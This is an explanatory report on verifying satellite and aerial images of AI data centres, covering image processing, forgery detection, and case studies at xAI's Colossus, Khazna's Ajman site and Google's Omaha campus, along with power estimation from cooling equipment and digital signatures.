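# Authenticating satellite and aerial images of AI data centres

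## Why images of AI data centres need authenticating

AI data centres house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and gigawatt sites are now appearing. Much of their cooling and power equipment stands outdoors, where satellites and aircraft can photograph it. Authenticating such a photograph means establishing that it is genuine, that its claimed location and date are correct, and that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it.

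Governments use satellite and aerial images of AI data centres to assess foreign competitors and the strain on their own electricity grids. AI companies use them to track rivals' construction, and residents use them to check whether a company is complying with its permits. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes these uses and adds that the images could also be used to verify future international agreements on AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains a public database of large sites. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers buy high-resolution images from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus, add free ones from Google Earth and the European Sentinel-2 satellites, and estimate electrical power from the number of cooling units they count. They estimate that the database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI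 computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Much can depend on a single image. In April 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee, showed 35 gas turbines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company had permits for 15. Residents complained, and xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines.

### What "authentic" can mean

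People who ask whether an image is authentic may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer the others.

Someone who asks whether an image is authentic may be asking whether anyone has changed the file's content since the sensor recorded it, apart from the provider's normal processing. An analyst can mostly settle this by comparing the file with the copy in the provider's archive, or by checking its digital signature if the provider attached one at the start. A digital signature is a cryptographic code that shows who issued a file and that it has not changed since. If there is neither a signature nor an archive copy, the analyst can run a forensic detector, software that looks for statistical traces of editing, but its score can be wrong.

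Someone who asks whether an image is authentic may be asking whether its caption is true, meaning that the image shows the stated place on the stated date. Forgery detectors can't catch a false caption attached to an intact file. It is more useful to compare roads, buildings and terrain with reference imagery, check the direction and length of shadows, and consult the provider's record of when its satellite passed over. Data centres are easy to mislabel because one company's halls tend to look alike. Epoch AI confirmed an Amazon site in Mississippi partly by its resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana, and the same resemblance would make it easier to pass one off as the other.

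People can dispute a claim about a data centre while accepting that the images of it are authentic. On 21 April 2025 Khazna, a data-centre builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the "steel structures" of its Ajman site were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images suggest that the steelwork neared completion only around August. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the announcement was premature, though it allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Analysts acting in good faith also misread authentic images. When Epoch AI first studied Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Correcting such errors requires outside evidence: permits, statements from the electricity utility,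 photographs from the ground, data from other kinds of sensor, or advice from somebody who knows the equipment.

Proving that an image is fake rules it out as evidence but doesn't settle whether the claim it supports is true. During the 2026 war with Iran, fake images of a damaged American base in Bahrain appeared in Iranian media. According to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), real images later showed that the base had been damaged, though in a different way.

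### From sensor to finished picture

The provider's "normal processing" is extensive, and hardly any user sees what the sensor recorded. The European Space Agency, for instance, keeps the three rawest levels of Sentinel-2 data to itself and releases two that it has already corrected and aligned to the map (Abady, Cannas and colleagues, 2022, *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images*).

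Many satellites carry a line of detectors instead of the rectangular chip found in an ordinary camera. As the satellite moves, the line sweeps over the ground and records long strips of pixels, which the provider stitches together. Other satellites, such as Planet's SkySats, take overlapping frames. Both methods produce separate bands, each a greyscale image of one range of wavelengths. The panchromatic band covers a wide range of wavelengths and has the finest detail. According to Abady and colleagues, pixels in Maxar's panchromatic products are 50 centimetres to 2 metres wide on the ground, and those in its colour products are 2 to 2.4 metres wide.

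The provider first corrects for differences in sensitivity between detectors. It then usually merges the sharp greyscale (panchromatic) band with the blurrier colour bands, which is called pansharpening. With 50-centimetre greyscale pixels and 2-metre colour pixels, each colour measurement covers sixteen pixels of the finished picture, so the colour of any single pixel is partly an estimate. In the next step, orthorectification, software uses a model of the terrain to move every pixel to its correct position on the map, calculating new pixel values from neighbouring old ones. Mosaicking joins several captures into one layer and evens out the colours along the seams. Because the captures can be from different dates, a single view in Google Earth can contain more than one date. Finally, the provider compresses the file for delivery.

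Forensic methods for ordinary photographs rely on traces that the camera and its processing leave across the whole frame. A consumer camera has a grid of coloured filters over one chip, and its software fills in the missing colours in a regular pattern. The chip also has a fixed noise pattern, and JPEG compression works in small square blocks. An edit disrupts these traces in the part of the image that was changed. A satellite image usually has no such colour grid. The noise of a line sensor runs in stripes along the flight path, orthorectification then resamples it, and a mosaic may combine the traces of several captures. A tool that looks for breaks in a regular pattern can therefore find no pattern, or mistake a harmless seam in a mosaic for a forgery. Abady and colleagues report that many methods developed for ordinary photographs perform poorly on satellite images for reasons like these.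 The same methods probably work better on pictures taken from a light aircraft with an ordinary camera.

Imaging instruments can produce effects that look like tampering. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, an annotated satellite view of a Meta data centre, treats coloured motion artefacts on the cooling fans as strong evidence that two buildings are in operation. A satellite can record its colour bands a fraction of a second apart, so a turning blade appears in a slightly different place in each band and leaves a coloured fringe. Someone new to satellite imagery might well mistake the fringe for clumsy retouching.

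Processing can also make an image non-genuine without any bad intent. Researchers have trained neural networks to remove clouds by generating the ground underneath, and Abady and colleagues class the results as non-genuine products whose origin users should know. At a building site that changes weekly, such an image could show ground that no sensor recorded that day. Buyers therefore need to know which processing steps the provider applied. Buying an image is also little guarantee that it is genuine. Matt Korda's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, mentions a Dutch company that sold the Federation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base.

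### Kinds of forgery, and how researchers score detectors

An unaltered image, often called "pristine" in research papers, is one whose content nobody has changed since capture, apart from normal processing. Local manipulation changes part of a real image, and includes splicing, copy-move and inpainting. Splicing pastes in content from another image, such as a row of chillers from a different site. Copy-move pastes in content from elsewhere in the same image, which can turn fifteen turbines into thirty or cover a generator with gravel. It is hard to judge in images of data centres because their equipment stands in rows of near-identical units. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill a chosen region, and might replace a substation with bare earth. A fully synthetic image comes entirely from a generative model.

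Detection means deciding whether an image as a whole is genuine or forged, and localisation means marking the pixels that someone changed. Abady and colleagues define localisation using a mask the same size as the image, with 1 at every manipulated pixel and 0 elsewhere, which the detector is meant to reproduce. For counting turbines, the mask can matter more than the detection result, since a change in a far corner of the image may not affect the count.

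Detectors also differ in what they are trained on. A one-class detector trains only on unaltered images and flags whatever departs from them. It needs no examples of forgery, but it may also flag genuine images from a satellite that its training data didn't cover. A supervised detector trains on labelled examples of genuine and forged images, and may miss forgeries made by a method that those examples didn't include.

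Researchers might, for example, score a detector that flags 30 of 1,000 genuine images and 80 of 100 forged ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | Share of genuine images that the detector calls forged | 30 of 1,000, or 3% |
| Miss rate | Share of forged images that it calls genuine | 20 of 100, or 20% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the share of genuine images it passes and the share of forged images it catches | (97% + 80%) ÷ 2 = 88.5% |
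| Area under the curve (AUC) | Chance that a random forged image gets a higher forgery score than a random genuine one | The forged image scores higher in 90 of 100 pairs: 0.90 |
| Pixel F1 | Harmonic mean of precision (share of marked pixels that the forger changed) and recall (share of changed pixels that the detector marks) | The forger changed 1,000 pixels; the detector marks 800, of which 600 are right: precision 0.75, recall 0.60, F1 0.67 |

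Plain accuracy would overstate this detector's performance. The detector classifies 1,050 of 1,100 images correctly, or 95%, but misses one forgery in five. A program that called every image genuine would reach 91% plain accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. The "area under the curve" refers to a curve that plots the share of forgeries caught against the false alarm rate as the threshold for a forgery verdict changes. An area of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect separation, but the area doesn't show how many false alarms an inspector will get at the threshold in use.

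Detector scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable because, as Abady and colleagues note, researchers tend to build their own test sets. Of the twelve detectors in their comparison, eight were trained or tested on free Landsat or Sentinel data, whose finest optical pixels are 10 metres wide. A whole chiller may occupy only one or two pixels of that size. The Federation of American Scientists says that identifying data-centre equipment requires a resolution of 50 centimetres or better. None of the twelve detectors has a test set of forged data centres, so applying their scores to such images requires extrapolation.

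### The Google Earth tool of July 2026

Forging a satellite image once took some skill with editing software. On 30 July 2026 Google added a text-to-image tool to Google Earth, the free map service that many investigators use to check other people's pictures. In *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, product manager Horowitz (2026) told users to zoom in to a place, press "create image" and type what they wanted to see. The tool started from the current map view, according to Google's *Generate images with Nano Banana (Experimental)*, and a "refine" button let users improve the result with further instructions.

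Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked Google's AI satellite image editor for fake images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran, a crash in Amsterdam and a bomb-cratered hospital in Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR, whose own reporters easily made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and of a flooded US Capitol. AFP generated images of an explosion in Paris and an Islamic State training ground in Syria, according to CTV News' *Google launches new satellite image AI tool alarming researchers*. Korda put an image of a fake Russian missile silo beside one of a real silo and invited readers of the Federation of American Scientists' site to tell them apart. An Axios reporter added craters to an image of an American air base by typing a few words, at no cost (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026).

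According to Google's help page, the tool's images carried a visible watermark and an invisible one (SynthID). Users could not download the images or share them outside Google Earth, but they took screenshots. On 31 July, a day after the launch, Google withdrew the feature while it worked on "stronger guardrails". In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, it cited screenshots that appeared to break its policies.

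None of these testers set out to forge a data centre, but doing so would be only slightly different from what they did. Google's own examples included a shopping district on an empty lot in Tokyo and a solar farm on a hillside, and asking for a row of turbines on a gravel yard is much the same. Because the tool started from a view of a real place, the surrounding roads and buildings could match the map, and the image could pass a check of its location alone.

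Withdrawing the tool mainly made forgery less convenient. Forgers had apparently already combined Google Earth images with Google's AI to make the Bahrain fakes, and in March DW's *Fact check* (2026) described fake satellite imagery as a new type of deception. Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat told NPR that the tool was "just streamlining the process", which he expected to make fakes spread further.

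### Genuine images that someone calls fake

Godin also worried that governments would now find it easier to dismiss real satellite images as fakes. Researchers have called this the "liar's dividend" since 2018. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone embarrassed by a real image can claim it is fake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a variant from April 2024, in which unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, then circulated it as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims are AI-generated. An investigator traced the original photograph, but the doctored version kept circulating.

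Officials tried to discredit satellite images before generative tools were common. In April 2022 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the bodies in the streets of Bucha, in Ukraine, had been "staged". Cyprus Mail's *Satellite images indicate that Bucha civilian atrocities were not staged* (2022) reports how the *New York Times* compared Maxar's satellite images with street-level video and confirmed the positions of the bodies. Russian officials and embassies tried to discredit the satellite images too, and the Centre for Information Resilience's *Disinformation & Denial* answered them with two independent satellite images and a comparison of shadows. Satellite images have also helped to expose fakes. A representative of Vantor, the successor to Maxar's imagery business, told AFP in a report that Dawn carried that images from the company's archive had helped to confirm that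 a set of photos was fake.

Companies have so far tended to dispute what images of their data centres mean rather than whether the images are real. When the analytics firm SynMax used satellite images to predict delays of more than three months at major American projects, the companies denied being behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. Such a denial invites questions about schedules and deliveries. It would be easier for an operator to call the image fake, because whoever published it would then have to show that it was real.

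xAI could have claimed that the Memphis photographs were faked. Someone had commissioned the flight specifically to look at the turbines, so xAI could have cited that person's interest in the result as well as how easily images can be edited. The photographer's original files would have helped to answer the claim. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite imagery could have served the same purpose as the flight. A second picture of the same yard, from a vendor with no stake in the dispute, would have been even harder to dismiss.

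## What an image has to show at a compute facility

An analyst should write down the claim before examining the image. "xAI is breaking the law in Memphis" is too vague to check against a photograph. "On 31 March 2025, 35 gas turbines stood beside the Colossus building in Memphis" gives a place, a date, a type of object and a number, each of which the analyst can check. The wording also determines how detailed and how accurately dated the image has to be. Turbines are large enough to count in many commercial satellite images, and an error of a week in the date would hardly matter unless the company was adding or removing turbines that week. An image of the outside could not by itself establish that Colossus holds 200,000 chips.

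### Equipment and resolution

Resolution here means ground sampling distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. The Federation of American Scientists sets a threshold of 50 centimetres for data-centre equipment, but the small fans on chillers are visible only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres. The Federation drew its descriptions mainly from American sites and treats them as guidelines, since layouts vary a good deal.

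| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel width needed | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, new roofs | Large changes in colour and outline | 10 m | Any other big building project |
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Warehouse, which has trucks and loading bays but no cooling equipment |
| Substation | Grey lot with steel frames and box-shaped transformers | 50 cm | Switchyard (no transformers), or a neighbour's substation |
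| Gas turbines | Rows of units with round exhaust stacks and square air-inlet filters | 50 cm | Backup generators |
| Backup generators | Small, pale rectangles in rows along the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Chillers |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 50 cm for the box, under 30 cm for the fans | Backup generators |

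A fan 2 metres across spans about seven pixels in an image with 30-centimetre pixels and four in one with 50-centimetre pixels. A fan 1 metre across spans about three and two pixels respectively, and at two pixels it is little more than a dark dot. If blur hides the fans, analysts can't count them reliably and may also mistake chillers for backup generators, since both are pale boxes in neat rows and analysts tell them apart mainly by the fans.

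Coarse images are still useful for measuring a site's land area. Epoch AI used free Sentinel-2 images to measure Colossus and two other sites, with some help from blueprints and published photographs.

Equipment can also be missing from an unaltered image for innocent reasons. Operators may put substations indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and water-cooled chillers are usually indoors in any climate. The power plant may be at another site. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* notes that xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre, across the state line in Mississippi. An image of only the Memphis building would not have shown them, so the claim has to specify how much ground the image must cover.

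### From fans to megawatts to chips

Chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outside. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, told 404 Media that cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". Epoch AI uses cooling for many of the estimates in *AI Data Centers*, its directory, which covered 75 sites in August 2026.

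An analyst first identifies the type of cooling, then counts the units and, if the pixels allow it, counts and measures the fans. Epoch AI has fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model takes the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor area it covers, and estimates how much heat it can remove. Two formulas then give electrical power:

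IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw. The cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, and dividing by the "cooling overhead" takes that share out. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for big cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence for a different value.

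Estimating the number of chips requires information that isn't in the image. If the company hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI infers the type from what the site's owner had already bought, allowing three months between sale and installation. It then divides the building's IT power by the power per chip, which it first raises to cover the rest of the server and the network. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, it multiplies the power per chip by 1.74. A building with 79 megawatts of IT power and non-Nvidia chips that draw 1 kilowatt each would hold about 45,400 chips (79,000 ÷ 1.74). If each were twice as fast as an H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit, the building would have about 91,000 "H100-equivalents".

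In one test, at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the method's estimate of cooling capacity was within 1% of a figure derived from a permit document. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit document listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is 211.7 megawatts by standard industry conversions (3 gallons a minute per cooling-tower ton, 4,396 watts per ton).

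That agreement is only about cooling, however, and the step to IT power is less clear. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 megawatts of IT power, little more than a third of the cooling figure. According to the methodology, cooling capacity should fall between IT power and total facility power, which here means between 79 and about 95 megawatts at a PUE of 1.2. Perhaps Google installed spare towers or sized its towers for extreme heat, but neither the methodology nor the site's entry explains the gap. Applying the published formula to the image alone would give an IT power of 175 megawatts or more, over twice Epoch AI's figure.

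According to Epoch AI, product specifications suggest that true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to double its model's output, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI also estimates that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is roughly 71 to 140 megawatts.

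The range of 77% to 118% probably overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI initially found larger errors and then adjusted the model using the same reference values. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which announced Epoch AI's database, describes estimating capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". That description is more justified for sites where Epoch AI has several kinds of evidence. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it compared six estimates of power per building, which ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

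### The dispute over what optical images can show

Colossus is a harder case than Omaha because it uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site run from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and calls this consistent with the published capacity of 300. The range is equally consistent with 220 or 480, so an inspector couldn't use it to check whether the site exceeds a limit of 400 megawatts.

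The substations gave a more precise figure. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, published a Google Earth image on which it had marked two substations, one of 8 megawatts and a future one of 150 megawatts. A later satellite image shows a third, about as large as the second, and the Federation's analyst inferred that it too could supply about 150 megawatts. The utility had by then announced that xAI would receive another 150 megawatts, which agrees with the inference but means it wasn't a blind prediction. The inference also depended on the utility's figure for the second substation, because the image showed only that the two yards were about the same size.

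In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing resources behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, they argued that the number and type of chips and the power consumed are all difficult to determine from an image. The Federation accepts that images can't show chips under a roof, but says they are still valuable for verifying visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for making broad estimates of capacity.

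Heim and Pilz seem to be right about chips. Epoch AI gives the first and third buildings at Omaha the same capacity, 79 megawatts, but estimates that the first holds the equivalent of 40,000 H100s and the third 111,000. The difference comes from Epoch's assumptions about which chips Google had available when each building opened, not from anything visible in the images.

An image can show how much cooling is installed but not how hard it is working, which limits what the image can show about power use. Federation of American Scientists analysts can count cooling towers but can't read the speed of the fans. Analysts usually have to infer when a building starts operating, too. Epoch AI dates the opening of Omaha's third building to 30 June 2026 because an image from mid-May showed little construction left to do. Some data halls have almost no visible features that indicate their capacity. Amazon's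 standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover it, yet Epoch AI says that such a building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

The reply is stronger on construction. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that analysts might estimate how many rows of server racks a building will hold from images of the hall floor taken before the roof goes on. It gives no worked example of this, but it does give a detailed one on construction dates.

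### Construction dates at Ajman

In October 2024 Khazna announced a data centre in Ajman with a footprint of 100,000 square metres and 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. It said on 15 October that it had broken ground. Even a coarse Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth, which the Federation of American Scientists accepts as confirmation. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

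The image of unfinished foundations that the Federation relies on was taken 18 days before the April 2025 announcement about the "steel structures", so it can't refute the claim on its own. It does make the claim very hard to believe, because Khazna would have had to finish the foundations and put up the steel in those 18 days.

The later images are better evidence. Those from 28 May and 10 June show pale material, probably concrete slabs, over the dark foundation layer. By 22 August thin metal frames were going up across most of the building, but the foundation was still exposed at the eastern end. If those frames are what Khazna meant by steel structures, it was about four months early.

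To defend Khazna with a forgery, someone would have to add steelwork across a very large building, consistently in several images. Changing a date would be far easier. If the August image had circulated with an April date, every pixel would have been genuine and the announcement would have looked nearly right. An analyst checking the Ajman finding should therefore focus mainly on the dates of the later images. Resolution matters less because the relevant features are tens of metres wide.

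An image's date is also needed to judge whether the project was late. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A Sentinel-2 image from 13 November, six weeks after that quarter ended, shows the roof still under construction, though well advanced. Khazna had already given a new date in the April announcement, December 2026, for the "initial project phase". The Federation finds this more realistic because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, and December 2026 would be 26 months after the project was announced.

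### Turbines and permits at Colossus

The dispute at Colossus was more about the law than the picture. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents community groups in Memphis, obtained the aerial photographs with help from SouthWings, which provided the flight. The Federation of American Scientists dates the photograph it reproduces to 31 March 2025, and the Law Center published its count of 35 turbines on 9 April. According to the Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, the turbines had a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, about 12 each. A public gas-fired power plant in nearby Brownsville has a capacity of 425 megawatts.

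Local sources contradict the Federation's account that xAI had held permits for 15 turbines since 2024. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that when lawyers asked the county health department in August 2024 for any permits it had issued for the site, the department found none. A 2024 Daily Memphian headline sums up the official position at the time: *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*.

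A Memphis coalition (2024) of community and environmental groups challenged that position in a letter to the department on 26 August. The coalition suggested that the position rested on an exemption for "nonroad engines" in the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines in January 2025, and the county granted it on 2 July. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines*, also reports that the permit for 15 turbines came after months in which the company operated as many as 35. So on the day of the flight xAI almost certainly had no air permit for any of its turbines, and had applied for one covering only 15.

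In December 2025, the local air pollution board dismissed as moot the lawyers' appeal against the county's decisions. A month later, the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable or temporary turbines require permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center sees this as confirming what the community groups had argued.

The evidence needed from the photograph depended on which of these rules applied. The lawyers believed xAI was breaking the law before anyone flew over the site, so the count of 35 turbines showed the scale of the violation. The county believed temporary turbines needed no permit, in which case a count could not prove a violation. Once the permit for 15 turbines was in force, a sixteenth would have been evidence of a breach.

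The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October 2025 and concluded that xAI was keeping to the limit. The count supports that conclusion but shows little about how xAI was using the turbines. The Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group that supported the project, describes the 15 permitted turbines as secondary emergency backup, but the Law Center says the permit xAI applied for would let them run around the clock. An ordinary photograph can rarely show whether a turbine is running. When the mayor of Memphis claimed in April 2025 that only 15 of the 35 turbines were in use, the Law Center had to commission thermal images to answer him, which indicated that more than 30 were operating.

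### The smallest edit that matters

If a permit allows 15 turbines, altering one turbine in an image may be enough to change the conclusion. Copying one into an image of 15 would make the site appear to violate its permit, and erasing one from an image of 16 would hide a real violation. The October image shows 12 turbines, so a forger would have to add four to make it show a violation.

Estimating power takes more arithmetic, as the Omaha building shows. Each of its seven towers provides about 30 of its 210.5 megawatts of cooling. If Epoch AI's estimate of IT power fell in proportion to cooling, each tower would account for about 11 of the 79 megawatts. Two fans 5.5 metres across occupy a rectangle of at least 5.5 by 11 metres, or 60.5 square metres. A pixel covers 0.09 square metres at a resolution of 30 centimetres and 0.25 square metres at 50 centimetres.

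| Towers erased | Cooling lost from the estimate | IT power lost | Pixels changed at 30 cm | Pixels changed at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30 MW | 11 MW | 670 | 240 |
| 2 of 7 | 60 MW | 23 MW | 1,340 | 480 |
| All 7 | 210.5 MW | 79 MW | 4,700 | 1,700 |

These pixel counts are minimums, because a careful forger would also have to alter the pipes, the shadow and the casing around the fans. Even so, the rectangle around one tower's fans takes up only 0.006% of the roughly 11 million pixels in an image of one square kilometre at 30-centimetre resolution. The missing 11 megawatts would power about 5,700 H100-equivalents with the chips that Epoch AI assigns to the first building at Omaha, and about 16,000 with those it assigns to the third.

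Chillers would be more work to erase than cooling towers. The largest air-cooled unit in Trane's *High-Performance Chillers for High-Density Data Centers* (2025), a manufacturer's brochure, removes up to 3 megawatts of heat, so a forger would have to erase ten to hide as much cooling capacity as one Omaha tower provides. The chillers at Abilene have 24 fans each. If the fans were a metre wide and stood in two rows of twelve, ten such units would cover at least 2,700 pixels at 30-centimetre resolution, four times as many as the tower. A forger might do better to blur the fans so that an analyst mistakes the chillers for generators.

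If someone erased all seven cooling towers from the image, an experienced analyst would ask why a large data hall had no visible cooling. If only one or two were erased, the remaining row would look ordinary. A gap in the row would be weak evidence of tampering, since Epoch AI noticed that the towers on Omaha's third building stand unusually far apart and treated this as a quirk of the site.

An analyst couldn't detect the alteration from the estimate alone either. Removing two towers would lower the estimate to five sevenths of its proper value, an error of a factor of 1.4, and Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within that factor only 80% of the time. Comparing the image with the permit's figure for total cooling would help in some cases. Removing one tower would lower the model's output to 180 megawatts, or 85% of the 211.7 in the permit, but the model has made larger errors on unaltered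 images. Removing two would lower it to 71%, which is below any result Epoch AI has reported.

A permit that lists the number of towers would be a better check, because model error can't explain why an analyst counts six towers when the permit lists seven. But the missing tower might not have been installed yet. In July 2024, Google was still installing the towers at Omaha's second building, and only three were in place. To find out whether a forger erased the tower, the analyst needs the provider's original file or another image from about the same date.

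## Obtaining an image whose history can be traced

How an analyst got an image, and what records came with it, mainly determine whether the analyst can see the provider's original file or show that a copy matches it. The most useful record is a chain of custody, which lists everyone who held the file between the sensor and the user, and what each did to it. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data portal, the record for a satellite image should include the sensor, the exact time and location, and every processing step.

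### Six ways to get an image

| Route | Who could have altered the image | Record that usually comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| New collection, ordered from a satellite company | The company, its contractors, any marketplace in between | The order itself, metadata, occasionally a signature |
| Purchase from an archive | The same people, over a longer period | Metadata, and an archive copy that others can buy too |
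| Public programme | The agency, its contractors, any website that copies the data | Published metadata, and signed records for European Sentinel data |
| Commissioned flight | The photographer and the client | Original camera files, flight log |
| The data centre's operator | The operator, who has a stake in the result | Whatever the operator hands over |
| Found online | Anyone | Often just a caption |

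Ordering a new collection gives analysts the most control because they choose the place and dates. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established companies deliver metadata that identifies the sensor, time, location and chain of custody. When that chain is intact, Stephen Wood of Vantor told the magazine, "you know that nobody outside the organization could have touched an image". The organization's staff and contractors still could have. *A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations* (2022), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, describes a shift towards outsourcing ground stations and image processing to other firms, which attackers might compromise. Marketplaces add another link to the chain. Customers have been able to order new Vantor images through a platform called SkyFi since January 2026 (Oxford, 2026, *SkyFi adds Vantor data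 to expand access to high resolution earth imagery*).

Archives are better for settling an argument, because anyone who doubts an analyst's copy can buy the same scene and compare. Vantor's archive dates back to 1999 and includes images with pixels as fine as 30 centimetres, according to NASA's *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer* (2026). After militants attacked the airport in Niamey, Niger, in January 2026, news reports carried a picture said to show the airport, with AI-generated smoke and fires. Vantor's staff compared it with the company's own image of the airport from the same day and found that the picture showed a different airport.

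A supplier can also refuse to sell. GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists, reports that by April 2026 Planet was indefinitely withholding all its images of the Middle East from the public at the American government's request. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Vantor also announced tighter controls during conflicts. Anyone checking the Ajman site that spring would presumably have had to do without Planet's images.

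Images from a commissioned flight have a short chain of custody, and the analyst can ask for the original camera files and a record of who has held them since. But the client often wants a particular result, as the lawyers in Memphis did.

An image from the data centre's own operator has the same weakness to a greater degree, but it can still be useful. When the *Washington Post* investigated damage to American bases during the Iran war, it used satellite images from Iran, one of the combatants, and verified them with help from a lower-resolution European satellite. Checking against a lower-resolution satellite works for large features such as a new building, but it wouldn't work for a single cooling tower at Omaha, whose fans cover less ground than one Sentinel-2 pixel.

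Images found online are the hardest to trace. On 28 February 2026 MizarVision, a Chinese AI company, posted a colour picture of a burning ship at an Iranian naval base. It closely resembled one that Vantor had released earlier that day from WorldView-1, a satellite that records only in black and white. Wood said that MizarVision had added the colour with an AI program. The ship may well have been burning, but an analyst couldn't use such a picture for anything that depends on colour, such as the coloured fringes that turning fans leave in satellite images. Geoawesome, a trade site, points out that cropping, recompression and screenshots also remove many of the traces that forensic software detects. Looking for the original is usually quicker than analysing the copy.

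### How a digital signature works

Metadata alone is weak evidence because anyone with the file can edit the metadata as easily as the image. A digital signature makes such edits detectable.

The issuer starts by running the file through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different code. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by a single bit in standard computer text. Nobody has found a practical way to alter a file and keep its SHA-256 code the same.

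The issuer also has two keys, long numbers that work as a pair. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. It signs the file by encrypting the hash with the private key, which produces the signature. The recipient decrypts the signature with the public key, computes the hash of the file that arrived, and compares that hash with the decrypted one. If they match, the file is identical to the one that the holder of the private key signed. Anyone can still read a signed image, so a public programme can sign the data it publishes.

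*Digital Signature of Aleph Deliverables*, by the satellite company Satellogic, describes how the company has signed every delivery since 8 September 2025. Satellogic lists the SHA-256 hash of each file in a document called a manifest, signs the manifest with its private key, and publishes the public key on its website. If a forger erased a cooling tower from one of the images, that file would no longer match its hash in the manifest. If the forger updated the hash in the manifest too, the manifest would no longer match its signature. The forger could sign the new manifest with a different private key, but the check would still fail for anyone who used the public key from Satellogic's site. The check ignores files that the manifest doesn't list, so someone could add an extra image to the folder without causing an error.

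Capella Space, which operates radar satellites, supplies a *Digital signature digest file* with each order. The file lists hashes, but Capella describes no signature made with a private key. A forger who passed on an altered image could therefore compute new hashes and change the list to match. Someone who downloads the list directly from Capella's site can still use it to check a file that came from elsewhere.

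Signatures are awkward to use with satellite images because a signature matches only the exact bits that were signed, and almost everything an analyst does to an image changes its bits. Cropping to the data centre removes most of the file. Reprojection, which fits the image to a different map grid, recalculates nearly every pixel, and sharpening does much the same. After any of these steps, the signature fails just as it would after a forgery. Even saving the file again can break the signature. The Sandia paper notes that TIFF, a common format for satellite images, lets software store the same pixels and metadata in different orders.

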